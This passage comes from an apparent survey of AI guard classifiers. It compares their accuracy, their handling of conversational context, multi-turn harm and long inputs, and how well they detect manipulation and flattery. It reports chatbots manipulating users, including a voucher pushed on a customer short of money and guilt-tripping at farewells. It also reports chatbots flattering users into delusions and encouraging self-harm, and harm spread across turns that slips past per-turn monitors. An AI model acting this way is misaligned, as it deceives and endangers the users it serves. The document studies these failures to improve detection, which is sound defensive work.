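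Suppose a text is both violent and hateful, but GPT-4.1 labeled it only as violent. If GLiGuard gives hate a score of 0.73, the loss for that label is 1.31, compared with 0.31 if the dataset had also recorded hate. Training therefore pushes down a correct score. Ovalle and colleagues reduce this problem in Iris by ignoring most unrecorded categories, but GLiGuard's published loss includes them all.

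### How the labels change the verdict

GLiGuard combines its outputs with fixed rules. Unlike the weighted rules in R²-Guard, these are absolute:

- A text is unsafe if the safety output is "unsafe" or if GLiGuard assigns any harm category.
- An optional rule also makes a prompt unsafe if GLiGuard assigns any jailbreak strategy.
- A reply is safe if GLiGuard detects a refusal.

The first rule can flag a text even when every harm score is below 0.5, because GLiGuard then assigns the highest-scoring label. For example, if hate scored 0.30, "benign" 0.28 and every other label lower, GLiGuard would assign hate and the rule would flag the text as unsafe.

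The refusal rule is meant to prevent false alarms, since a polite refusal may mention the harmful subject. But it would presumably also pass a rude refusal such as "No. Look it up yourself, you idiot", though this is inferred from the rule and not tested. GLiGuard also has no category for ordinary insults, and its hate category covers only attacks on protected characteristics.

Zaratiana and colleagues tested what the harm and jailbreak rules add to the safety output. The table shows average F1, in per cent, across five prompt benchmarks and four reply benchmarks.

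| Outputs used | Prompts | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 87.0 | 82.7 |
| Safety and harm categories | 87.7 | 82.7 |
| Safety and jailbreak strategies | 87.2 | – |
| All three | 87.3 | – |

For replies, the harm categories don't change F1 on average. They raise it by 2.1 points on one benchmark and lower it by 0.4 to 0.9 points on the other three. The 0.7-point gain for prompts may be slightly overstated, because the team chose the rule that scored best on these same benchmarks.

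The experiment only changes how GLiGuard uses its finished outputs, so it doesn't show whether learning the categories improved the safety output. Testing that would require training a version without the categories. The experiment also leaves out the refusal rule. The team argues that its rules can add to recall without reducing it. This is true of the harm rule, but the refusal rule can reduce recall by turning a correct "unsafe" into "safe".

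### Accuracy and speed against larger guards

The next table compares GLiGuard with guards that have 23 to 90 times as many parameters. The first two score columns give the published average F1 in per cent. The last score column leaves out the benchmark based on PKU-SafeRLHF.

| Guard | Parameters (billions) | Prompts | Replies | Replies without PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 8 | 88.7 | 84.1 | 88.6 |
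| GLiGuard | 0.3 | 87.7 | 82.7 | 82.1 |
| WildGuard | 7 | 88.0 | 82.4 | 88.5 |
| NemoGuard | 8 | 84.6 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 | 82.5 | 70.8 | 80.3 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 7 | 89.4 | 69.3 | 71.3 |
| ShieldGemma | 27 | 69.6 | 66.5 | 71.2 |

GLiGuard's second place on replies depends heavily on PKU-SafeRLHF, where it scores 84.5 and the next-best guard scores 70.5. Without that benchmark, it trails Qwen3Guard by 6.5 points instead of 1.4. It is weakest on XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, scoring 74.3 to WildGuard's 94.7. Its performance is still impressive for its size.

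GLiGuard's speed advantage is clearer. It takes 26 milliseconds to process a text of 64 tokens, while Qwen3Guard takes 426. For 1,024 tokens, the times are 73 and 486 milliseconds. Qwen3Guard's time barely depends on the length of the text, which suggests that the model spends most of that time writing its answer. ShieldGemma is more than three times as large as Qwen3Guard, but it writes only "yes" or "no" and takes 85 milliseconds for the 64-token text. All these times come from a standard software library, and software built for fast text generation might narrow the gap.

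None of these F1 scores measures how accurately the classifiers assign categories, because the benchmarks check only whether the final verdict is right. Newer results often have the same limitation. For example, *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports an average F1 of 90.9 for a guard with 0.8 billion parameters, but that score also measures only how well the guard decides whether prompts are harmful.

### Category scores from larger models

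A large guard can also score every label in one pass. Iris, built by Ovalle and colleagues, has 28.7 billion parameters but uses only 3.2 billion for each token. They started with a 32-layer language model and kept the first 18 layers, because the representations there predicted violations better than those in the last layer. They replaced the part that writes text with two output layers, one for prompts and one for replies, each producing 14 sigmoid scores.

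OpenAI's moderation service, described at the start of the report, also scores each category separately and can flag several for one text.

Computed scores also make it easier to limit false alarms. Ovalle and colleagues set each guard's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of safe replies. At those thresholds, Iris caught 93.2% of harmful replies, and the next-best guard, Shieldstral, caught 65.7%. GLM-5.3-Flash, a general language model that reasons before it answers, caught 48.3%, although it had the second-highest F1 when judged by its written verdicts. Its scores cluster near 0 or 1, the same problem that Chegini and colleagues found in guards that reason.

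Iris's lead is probably larger because the test follows the same policy as Iris's training data. On six public benchmarks for replies, Shieldstral had a higher average F1 than Iris with the original labels (0.853 against 0.820). Iris scored higher (0.933 against 0.904) after the team removed items whose labels conflicted with its policy, as judged by two language models.

### How well do they predict the categories?

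Identifying the right harm categories was harder than detecting harm for a moderation model that Ji and colleagues trained on PKU-SafeRLHF in 2024. The model classified question-answer pairs as safe or unsafe with 93% accuracy, but predicted exactly the right categories, out of 19, only 71.3% of the time.

Even the exact-match score of 71.3% may overstate how well the moderator labels unsafe pairs. Its published error rates imply that about 45% of the test pairs were unsafe. If the score includes the safe pairs, for which the correct set of harms is empty, the moderator found the full set for only about 46% of the unsafe ones.

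In the same test, OpenAI's moderation service caught 5% of unsafe pairs, and Google's Perspective API, which scores toxic language, caught 11%. A likely reason for these low rates is that many answers in PKU-SafeRLHF use polite language to help with crimes. The results are too old to describe OpenAI's current service, whose accuracy varies widely between categories, as noted earlier.

da Cruz Filho and colleagues found similar variation in Llama Guard 3. The table gives F1 on 1,176 prompts, each with one correct category. DistilBERT is one of the small classifiers they trained on labels from the larger Llama Guard.

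| Category | Llama Guard 3, 8B | Llama Guard 3, 1B | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 0.775 | 0.610 | 0.703 |
| Sexual content | 0.734 | 0.762 | 0.646 |
| Self-harm | 0.684 | 0.616 | 0.671 |
| Hate and defamation | 0.513 | 0.634 | 0.482 |
| Harmful advice | 0.416 | 0.407 | 0.309 |
| Sensitive information | 0.389 | 0.417 | 0.366 |
| Non-violent crime | 0.384 | 0.366 | 0.323 |
| Average | 0.556 | 0.545 | 0.500 |

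When these models make a mistake on a harmful prompt, they usually label it safe rather than assign the wrong category. Models of all sizes do badly on harmful advice, which da Cruz Filho and colleagues attribute to how the category is defined. That is plausible, because a request for medical or legal advice often looks harmless until someone answers it. But the small classifiers were trained on Llama Guard's labels, so they would miss the same harms it does even if the definition were perfect. Testing guards trained on data labeled independently of Llama Guard would help separate the two explanations.

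Iris has much better results by category, and its results are for replies instead of prompts. In the table, each guard may flag at most 5% of safe replies. Under "any category", a harmful reply counts as caught if any of the 14 category scores is high enough. Under "right category", the score for the recorded harm must be high enough. The last column gives the best result among the other guards, which only had to detect that the reply was harmful.

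| Harm | Replies | Iris, any category | Iris, right category | Best other guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 75 | 100.0% | 97.3% | 78.7% |
| Cyber offence | 75 | 97.3% | 97.3% | 77.3% |
| Privacy | 65 | 95.4% | 95.4% | 64.6% |
| Sex crimes | 63 | 95.2% | 95.2% | 66.7% |
| Hate and harassment | 59 | 94.9% | 94.9% | 81.4% |
| Sexual content | 52 | 98.1% | 94.2% | 96.2% |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | 48 | 95.8% | 93.8% | 81.2% |
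| Self-harm | 74 | 93.2% | 93.2% | 51.4% |
| Chemical weapons | 120 | 91.7% | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| Child safety (non-sexual) | 79 | 94.9% | 88.6% | 43.0% |
| Coercive control | 95 | 89.5% | 88.4% | 54.7% |
| Biological weapons | 97 | 87.6% | 87.6% | 53.6% |
| Violence | 58 | 86.2% | 86.2% | 72.4% |
| Illegal activities | 80 | 90.0% | 85.0% | 67.5% |

These figures measure recall and don't account for wrong extra labels. A detector that raised all 14 scores whenever it detected any harm would do equally well in both Iris columns. Each test reply has only one recorded category, so the benchmark can't distinguish a correct second label from a false one.

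### A test with complete sets of labels

Zhang, Zhang and Mi (2025), in *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, tested the language model Llama-3.1-8B on 3,000 posts from the social network Mastodon. Annotators could give each post one or more of the labels benign, negative, spam and toxic, and about a third of the posts had more than one. The model's prompt included 48 labelled examples, each with a reason for its labels. For each new post, the model wrote a reason and marked every label "true" or "false", so it couldn't stop after naming one.

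The model predicted the exact set of labels for 70.7% of posts, and its average Jaccard score was 0.831. Labeling every post benign would have been exactly right for 47.9%. The next table compares its F1 with the F1 on a version of the task that allowed only one label per post.

| Label | One label per post | Several labels allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.921 | 0.895 |
| Negative | 0.639 | 0.859 |
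| Spam | 0.834 | 0.795 |
| Toxic | 0.563 | 0.837 |

The overlap between labels helps explain the large gains for "negative" and "toxic". About three quarters of toxic posts were also negative, and about a third of negative posts were also toxic. A single-label test forces a fairly arbitrary choice between the two labels for posts that are both. The correct answers also differ between the two versions, so some of the gain comes from fairer scoring, not better predictions.

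This task had only four broad labels, so it was easier than sorting replies into 14 or 19 kinds of harm. People, not chatbots, wrote the posts, and negative sentiment is not always harmful. But the same true-or-false format would work with a guard's categories. Testing it on chatbot replies labeled with every harm they contain would show whether it finds the second harms that written lists leave out.

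## How much does the rest of the conversation matter?

The reply "I agree" is harmless after a remark about the weather, but not after a slur or after a user describes a plan to hurt themselves. A detector that reads only the reply must give it the same labels in all three cases.

Earlier turns can matter in three ways. The user's last message can change what a reply means, as with "I agree". The user may have revealed something that makes an ordinary reply dangerous for them, such as an eating disorder before a request for a strict diet plan. Harm can also build up over many replies. A chatbot might name a stranger's employer, then their gym, then the hours when they go running, until the user knows where to find the stranger. A detector that checks each reply separately could reasonably pass all of them.

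### What three earlier turns added

Zhang and colleagues give the example of "hmm that's what you sound like tho", which is innocent after "I'm a little tired" but unacceptable after a racist remark. To measure the effect of context on their Twitter data, they gave BERT up to three earlier utterances along with the one it was classifying, and also tried giving it only one speaker's earlier turns. The table shows macro F1 in per cent.

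| Earlier turns in the input | 2 classes | 11 classes | 18 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.37 | 60.37 | 55.57 |
| Same speaker's only | 81.17 | 60.92 | 55.14 |
| Other speaker's only | 81.78 | 61.13 | 55.67 |
| Both speakers' | 81.93 | 61.01 | 57.97 |

With two classes, the 1.6-point gain came from recall, which rose from 78.16% to 81.02% while precision fell slightly. With 18 classes, precision and recall both improved.

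The other speaker's turns helped slightly more than the same speaker's, which fits the results for MCRF's transition tables. With 18 classes, though, neither speaker's turns alone made much difference. This may be because a dialogue is hard to follow with every other turn missing, but differences of half a point could also be due to chance.

Adding context lowered F1 for three categories at the 11-class level, for three at the 18-class level, and at some positions in the dialogue. Zhang and colleagues think the extra text may add noise that makes training harder. BERT's input was also limited to 128 tokens, which a reply and three long tweets could exceed.

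### Replies that look safe alone

Context made a much larger difference in DiaSafety, a dataset introduced in *On the Safety of Conversational Models* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021). It has 11,492 message-reply pairs taken from Reddit, existing datasets and chatbot output. Annotators first judged each reply alone, and the team kept only replies judged safe. The final label, safe or unsafe, also depends on the message.

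The team trained classifiers based on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, with and without the message. The table gives F1 in per cent.

| Category | Example | Reply only | Message and reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offending the user | "Aren't you?", to a user who calls the chatbot a troll | 63.0 | 85.2 |
| Ignoring a risk | Endorsing suicide when a user asks about it | 59.2 | 77.2 |
| Unauthorised expertise | Medical advice from a general chatbot | 90.9 | 94.5 |
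| Agreeing with toxicity | "I agree", after praise for violence | 80.9 | 94.5 |
| Biased opinion | Calling the people of a country lazy when a user mentions flying over it | 48.6 | 66.0 |
| Safe | – | 81.2 | 86.8 |
| Average | – | 70.6 | 84.0 |

An average of 70.6 without the message is surprisingly high for replies that are supposed to look safe alone. The way the team collected and labelled the data partly explains this. Medical advice is easy to recognise from its wording. For the "agreeing with toxicity" category, the team labelled replies with a classifier that detects agreement, so the words "I agree" are a strong clue to the label. Most agreement in ordinary conversation is harmless, so the same clue would cause many false alarms there.

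The labels for ignored risks are also unreliable. Annotators agreed on them with a kappa of only 0.24, so the scores for that category are less trustworthy than the others.

Existing detectors did badly on DiaSafety. When Google's Perspective API received only the reply, its macro F1 was 40.8, below the 50.8 for random guessing. Adding the user's message raised this to 58.3, but F1 on safe replies fell from 70.2 to 58.8. Sun and colleagues point out that some of the messages contain toxic language, so Perspective may have been scoring the user's words instead of the chatbot's. Lenin and colleagues had to train their detector not to do the same.

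Sun and colleagues' own classifiers scored 85.7 on the same test. An existing toxicity detector fine-tuned on DiaSafety scored only 79.9, so its earlier training on openly offensive text seems to have hurt its performance. The team recommends two separate checks, one on the reply alone and one on the reply in context.

### Why other researchers found almost no benefit

In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) found little sign that context helps classifiers. They first gave 250 comments from Wikipedia discussions to two groups of annotators. One group saw only the comment, and the other also saw the previous comment and the discussion title. The majority label differed for 13 comments (5.2%). Nine became toxic with context and four became harmless.

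They then trained several classifiers on up to 10,000 comments, with and without the previous comment. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. Random guessing gives 50%. BERT scored 73% to 76% without context and 73% to 75% with it. Perspective's score rose from 79.3% to 81.9% with context, but the difference was not statistically significant.

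This test could easily have missed a real benefit. Only 151 of the 10,000 comments labelled in context were toxic, so each test set contained about 30. If context mattered for a few of them, variation between test sets would hide the effect.

The 5.2% figure also understates how much context matters for finding harm. Annotators who saw the context marked 16 of the 250 comments as toxic, and nine of those, more than half, had been judged harmless without it. These counts are small, and because different people labelled the two versions, some of the changes may be ordinary disagreement between annotators.

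A larger study by some of the same researchers explains how context can matter greatly yet barely affect test scores. In *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021) collected new labels for 10,000 news-site comments whose original annotators had not seen the previous comment. The toxic-or-not label stayed the same for 94.7% of the comments, but some of the rest changed a lot. For instance, 70% of annotators found one comment toxic when they saw it alone, because it accused someone of bigotry, but none did after reading the anti-immigrant remark it answered.

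Adding the previous comment to Perspective's input had no visible effect on its average error over all comments, but it clearly reduced the error on comments for which context had changed the share of "toxic" votes by at least 20 percentage points.

Both results can hold. Suppose 50 of 1,000 replies need context, and a detector gets 90% of the other 950 right but only 30% of these 50. If context raises the 30% to 80%, overall accuracy rises only from 87% to 89.5%. If the extra text also causes 25 new mistakes among the other 950 replies, the gain disappears. In DiaSafety, the unsafe replies were chosen because they need context, so the average shows the full benefit.

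The share of chatbot replies whose labels depend on the rest of the conversation is unknown. It may well be higher than the 5% for website comments, because a chatbot's reply always responds to something, while a comment can often be understood alone. DiaSafety cannot be used to estimate this share because it is not a random sample.

### Replies that are harmful only for this user

*Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* calls a reply "user-specific unsafe" if it is safe for the general population but risky for a particular group of users. That 2025 paper is about chatbots, but the definition also creates a problem for detectors, which can recognise such a reply only if their input includes the relevant fact about the user.

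*CASTLE* (Jia, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested guard models on chatbots' answers to students. Each of the benchmark's 92,908 scenarios combines a question with a profile of the student, including age, personality, mood and recent results. In one scenario, an 18-year-old asks how to improve his test scores quickly. His profile shows that he is severely depressed and has just failed a test. A chatbot given only the question recommends practice tests and a study schedule, while one also given the profile suggests a smaller first step and talking to someone he trusts.

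Three guard models, Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, classified between 96.7% and 99.9% of the answers as safe. Their verdicts hardly depended on whether the chatbot had seen the profile. In English, for example, Llama Guard flagged 0.18% of answers written without the profile and 0.14% of those written with it. Yet in a smaller sample, one chatbot's average safety score rose from 1.96 to 3.92 out of 5 when it had seen the profile.

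These results show that the guards and the benchmark measure different things. The results are not detection rates, because an answer can score low for being generic or lacking empathy without being harmful. Blocking ordinary study advice would not help a depressed student much. It is also unclear whether the guards could see the profile.

*Safe for Whom?* (2025) gives the user's circumstances to the evaluator but not to the chatbot. A similar test for detectors would need to label the answers that are dangerous for the user, then compare how well detectors find them with and without the facts the user has revealed.

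### False alarms over a whole conversation

Conversations about mental health are a demanding test, because the same words can be part of therapy or a sign of crisis. In *MindGuard* (Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2026), ten psychologists played patients in 67 conversations with a language model, averaging 16.9 turns. Three others labelled each of the 1,134 user messages as safe, a risk of self-harm or a risk to others. Only 3.7% of the messages were unsafe, but about a quarter of the conversations contained at least one unsafe message.

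The detectors judged the user's messages, not the chatbot's replies, using all the earlier turns as context. The table shows how many safe messages each detector flagged when its threshold was low enough to catch 90% or 95% of the unsafe ones.

| Detector | False alarms at 90% detection | False alarms at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| MindGuard, 8B | 3.1% | 5.4% |
| MindGuard, 4B | 4.1% | 5.5% |
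| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 6.6% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120B | 8.4% | 13.3% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 71.3% | 79.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | 82.2% | 93.1% |

A false-alarm rate of 3.1% per message amounts to about 34 false alarms in this test set, or one for every two conversations, alongside about 38 correct alarms. The difference between 90% and 95% detection is only about two messages, so the ranking of the closest detectors is uncertain. The experiment has no version without the earlier turns, so it doesn't show how much they helped.

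Checking flagged messages a second time can reduce false alarms. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) describes a fast classifier that reads the current message and all previous turns, followed by a slower model that reasons about anything the classifier flags. On a public dataset, the second check raised precision from 90.7% to 98.2% and lowered recall only from 88.8% to 87.7%. That test does not show how the system performs in long conversations.

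Missed cases are harder to count because risk is rare in real use. In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), clinicians reviewed 600 conversations randomly chosen from 20,000 real ones to put an upper bound on the whole system's failure rate. If such a sample contains no failures, the true rate is probably below 3/600, or 0.5%. But this rate is a share of all conversations, so a system could stay below 0.5% and still miss many of the few conversations that involve risk.

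### Harm that builds up

A longer conversation gives a chatbot more chances to do something wrong. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) tests chatbots for undesirable behaviour such as flattery. The best-performing model failed at least one check in 32% of opening replies and in 39% of longer conversations. All 15 models tested both ways did worse on conversations, partly because each check covered several replies. Failures that add up in this way are separate, so a detector that judged every reply well could catch them all.

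Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, define a kind of harm that such a detector would miss. It has three conditions:

1. The conversation as a whole violates a policy.
2. Every turn, scored alone, stays below the detector's threshold.
3. A detector that scores each turn together with the history exceeds its own threshold at some point.

The chatbot that reveals a stranger's routine one fact at a time would meet all three. To find such cases, the team's framework tracks how far the conversation has moved from its opening topic, how much sensitive information has accumulated, and whether the chatbot is refusing less often.

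One benchmark contains 1,200 synthetic conversations of eight user turns each, and every harmful conversation has a harmless twin on the same topic. The equal length matters because in CoSafe, an older dataset, the gradual cases all have three user turns and the comparison cases all have one. A program that only counts turns therefore gets a perfect score on CoSafe.

On a reworded version of the benchmark, two small guard models and a general language model separated harmful from harmless conversations almost perfectly when they read the whole transcript, with AUCs of about 1.0. This suggests that the synthetic cases are too easy to show how well detectors handle subtle accumulation. Results on 972 conversations written by people were more varied:

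| Detector | AUC |
|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6B | 0.997 |
| The team's model, trained only on synthetic conversations | 0.919 |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 0.695 |

Even these scores may be too high. The harmful conversations came from CoSafe and the harmless ones from ShareGPT, a collection of ordinary chats. The conversations have the same number of turns, but a detector could still use other differences between the two sources to tell them apart.

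Access to the whole conversation doesn't guarantee better detection. In *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026), a general language model caught 47.1% of misuse when it checked turns separately, but only 36.2% when it read them together. A model designed for whole conversations caught over 92%.

### Harm buried in long text

Guard models also have trouble with length itself. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) placed short safe and unsafe texts inside neutral passages from Wikipedia and varied the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. On average, the share of unsafe texts that the guards caught fell by 50 percentage points. The table shows six of the guards.

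| Guard | Caught, 256 words | Caught, 4,096 words | Caught, 32,768 words | False alarms, 256 words | False alarms, 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% | 18.9% | 20.1% |
| PolyGuard, 7B | 91.9% | 87.0% | 50.3% | 32.8% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B (strict) | 87.9% | 80.0% | 33.5% | 15.3% | 4.8% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 66.1% | 25.9% | 14.5% | 7.9% | 1.8% |
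| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 55.5% | 9.1% | 7.3% | 7.4% | 1.4% |
| WildGuard, 7B | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% | 16.3% | 43.1% |

Twenty exchanges of about 200 words each total 4,000 words, so some guards fail at common conversation lengths. WildGuard's false alarms at the greatest length are mostly a technical failure, because many of its outputs were unreadable and the team counted those as wrong.

To find the cause, Chen and colleagues filled the whole input with copies of the unsafe text. Detection then fell by 18 points instead of 51. Most of the loss therefore comes from dilution, in which the unsafe text becomes a smaller share of the input. These models give each token a weight that sets its influence on the verdict, and the weights add up to a fixed total. As the harmless text grew, the weight on the unsafe text fell to between a third and a fifth of its earlier value.

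Wikipedia articles are a poor substitute for the earlier turns of a conversation, which are often relevant. Still, the result is a reason not to simply add the whole history to a detector's input.

Splitting the text into chunks and checking each one makes the harmful part a larger share of the guard's input. With chunk settings chosen by length, this improved the average performance of six guards by 22%. But chunking is unsuited to harm that builds up over several turns, because it can separate turns that are harmful only in combination. A detector may need to check recent replies closely and keep a separate record of the conversation, roughly as Mishra and colleagues propose.

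### Training data and labels

Many detectors learn mainly from single exchanges, such as those in BeaverTails. ROOST's *Mila's Suicide Prevention Guardrail* describes a new detector for replies that assist suicide and lists better use of context and support for several turns as remaining work.

Training on full conversations takes a lot of computation. If every turn becomes a training example that includes all the turns before it, the model must process n(n + 1)/2 turns for a conversation of n turns, which is 55 for ten turns and 210 for twenty. *Defensive M2S* (2026) compresses conversations before training so that the computation grows only in proportion to their length. Compression is risky when the harm depends on a detail that seemed unimportant earlier.

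Another obstacle is that most datasets label messages individually. Farinhas and colleagues warn that their classifiers may therefore miss gradual patterns. The researchers also give each message only its most urgent category, so a message that suggests danger to both the user and someone else gets one label.

A label for the whole conversation would cover harm that builds gradually, but it wouldn't identify which reply a filter should block. For that, a dataset also has to record when the conversation became harmful. Mishra and colleagues mark this moment in their synthetic data. In real conversations, annotators would have to agree on which of several acceptable-looking replies made the conversation harmful.

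## Can detectors see deceit, manipulation and emotional harm?

A single reply can also look acceptable and still do harm. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline customer who must choose between a $150 voucher and a $420 refund, and who says money is extremely tight. Without special instructions, the chatbot recommended the refund in all 20 trials. When the airline instructed it to promote the voucher, it replied that it would strongly suggest the voucher, considering how tight things were.

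That reply is polite and even sounds sympathetic. It does harm by leaving out the larger refund and using the customer's worry as a sales argument, so a classifier trained to recognize insults and threats will miss it. Deceit is even harder to detect, because a false delivery date reads exactly like a true one and a detector needs the real date to tell them apart. MCRF's failure on deceit is therefore unsurprising. Sometimes the wording and the facts are both fine and only the intended effect is wrong, as when a chatbot compliments a lonely user to keep them online.

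### Harsh language and harmful answers

In 2024, Ji and colleagues tested OpenAI's moderation service, Google's Perspective and two versions of Llama Guard on PKU-SafeRLHF. The OpenAI and Google tools had low recall.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | Safe answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation service | 0.96 | 0.05 | 0.2% |
| Perspective | 0.66 | 0.11 | 5.3% |
| Llama Guard | 0.90 | 0.59 | 5.5% |
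| Llama Guard 2 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 10.7% |

OpenAI's service was nearly always right when it flagged an answer, but it flagged almost none. Perspective flagged 11% of unsafe answers and 5% of safe ones, so it barely told them apart. The likely reason is that many unsafe answers are polite.

Llama Guard 2 found 87% of the same unsafe answers, which shows that polite wording doesn't always hide harm. An answer about concealing a bribe states its harmful advice openly, so a detector trained to detect help with crimes can find it. Manipulation differs because the advice itself may be legal and ordinary. The scores above combine all 19 harm categories, so they don't show how well any detector did on mental manipulation or psychological harm.

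Ji and colleagues described OpenAI's service as filtering five major categories of harm. The current model, which dates from September 2024, has 13, including two for advice on illicit acts. In OpenAI's test on public data, the model scored 0.747 on the broader of these two, where 1 is perfect. OpenAI's guide still lists no category for deceit, manipulation or emotional dependence. Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs Perspective, will keep it active only until December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

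### What companion chatbots do

Companies market companion chatbots as friends, partners or confidants, so users tell them things that make manipulation easier and careless replies more dangerous. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024; a different group from the malevolent dialogue team) studied 35,390 conversation excerpts that 10,149 users of the companion Replika had posted on Reddit between 2017 and 2023. Two researchers coded a random 2,000 excerpts, and GPT-4o labelled the full set, classifying 29.3% of the excerpts as containing harmful behaviour.

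| Category | Share of harmful cases | Behaviours included |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | 34.3% | Sexual misconduct, antisocial behaviour, physical aggression |
| Relational transgression | 25.9% | Disregard, control, manipulation, infidelity |
| False or misleading information | 18.7% | False claims about the world or about the chatbot |
| Verbal abuse and hate | 9.4% | Verbal abuse, biased opinions |
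| Substance abuse and self-harm | 7.4% | Encouraging or trivialising either |
| Privacy violations | 4.1% | Claims of spying on the user or misusing their data |

Verbal abuse and hate, which older detectors handle best, make up less than a tenth of the harmful cases. Some of the worst replies contain no hostile words. In one excerpt, Replika asked a user what they could do tomorrow to treat themselves. The user answered "die", and Replika told them to be mindful and enjoy the moment.

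The two human coders agreed with a kappa above 0.67 in every category, and GPT-4o agreed with them at 0.66. But GPT-4o probably flagged too much. Its rate of harm was 29.3%, while the researchers found harm in 454 of 2,000 random excerpts, or 22.7%, and that difference is far too large to be chance. If the human rate is right, more than a fifth of GPT-4o's flags are false alarms. The frequencies also don't show how often Replika produces harmful replies in ordinary use, because people choose which screenshots to post.

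In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) avoided that selection by simulating the users. A language model played nine people with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress, an eating disorder or an "incel" identity (that of men who blame women for their lack of a partner). A language model also labeled 15.2% of Replika's 1,674 replies as harmful. The rate reached 62.5% when the personas with eating disorders described making up for what they had eaten, but that figure is uncertain because it could be based on as few as eight replies.

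Juneja and Lomidze also ran a classifier with 28 emotion labels on the same replies. Curiosity was the main emotion in 39.8% of them and caring in 20.7%, while anger, annoyance and disgust each appeared in fewer than 1%. A detector that relied on hostile emotions would have missed nearly all the harm, because Replika did harm mostly by warmly going along with what the persona said.

### Guilt at leaving

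Some companion chatbots also pressure users who try to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), GPT-4o played users who chatted briefly with one of six apps and then said goodbye. The apps answered 37% of 1,200 farewells with one of six manipulative tactics, such as appealing to guilt ("You're leaving already?") or hinting at something the user would miss. In experiments with 3,300 US adults, such replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment.

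A remark such as "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" is harmless in most conversations, but suspicious when the user has just said goodbye. A detector could therefore look for a farewell in the user's message and then judge whether the reply pressures the user to stay. Farewells are fairly easy to detect, and De Freitas and colleagues found them in real conversations using a list of 60 expressions. But only 12% to 23% of conversations in their three datasets contained a farewell, so this check would cover a small part of what a manipulative chatbot can do.

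Operators can't count on users to report the rest. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative chatbot designs, participants recognised about 7.5 of 11 designs on average and often missed those that looked like ordinary help. *Affective AI Safety* (2026) argues that emotional dependence is similarly hard for users to notice, because a user who feels comforted doesn't see what they are losing.

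### Flattery and delusion

Flattery is hard to detect because agreeing with the user is often right. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) audits Google's Gemini models and finds 1,658 replies, or 18.78%, that passed the overall verdict but scored 3.0 or higher for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A separate score can reveal flattery that a pass-or-fail verdict misses. But people don't agree well on what counts as flattery. In *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?* (2026), a study of writing with chatbots, raters' agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.111 (kappa) for sycophancy, compared with 0.630 for policing the user's tone. The sycophancy figure is low partly because raters answered "yes" so often that chance agreement was high.

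Flattery can support some users' delusions. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) covers 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. The team defined 28 kinds of message and used a Gemini model to identify them. Of the chatbot messages, 37.5% ascribed grand significance to the user or their ideas, and 21.2% misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. Conversations tended to last longer after messages expressing romantic interest, but this doesn't show that those messages caused people to stay.

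More than 70% of the chatbots' messages had at least one marker of sycophancy. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the markers include summarising what the user has said, which good listeners also do. The sample can't show how common delusional conversations are, because Moore and colleagues looked for people who had come to harm.

Combining labels may separate support from harm better than using a single label. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) defines "unsafe empathy" as a reply that validates the user's emotions and also confirms a delusion or enables harm. In delusional conversations, 73% to 81% of the emotionally validating replies from open-source models met this definition, compared with fewer than 5% of those from two proprietary models. A detector with only an "empathy" label would treat the validating replies from both groups of models alike.

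### Replies to suicidal users

Moore and colleagues manually checked every message that the Gemini model had marked as expressing suicidal thoughts, and confirmed 69. The chatbots acknowledged the user's painful feelings in 66.2% of these cases, and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4%. In 9.9%, they encouraged or facilitated self-harm. They did worse with violent thoughts, discouraging violence in only 16.7% of cases. Moore and colleagues report in their summary and chart that the chatbots encouraged violent thoughts in a third of cases, but give 17% elsewhere in the paper.

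A detector that waits for users to state their distress explicitly may act too late. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) found that 54.8% of harmful replies in its simulated crises came in the early stages, when users expressed distress indirectly and without recognisable keywords.

Moore and colleagues report that two legal organisations filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in November 2025, alleging harms that included dependency, delusions and suicide. The next month, 42 US state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers to demand safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs". OpenAI had already described changes to ChatGPT in August 2025, such as pointing users to crisis hotlines and asking for human review when a user indicates a risk of physical harm.

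### A language model with written instructions

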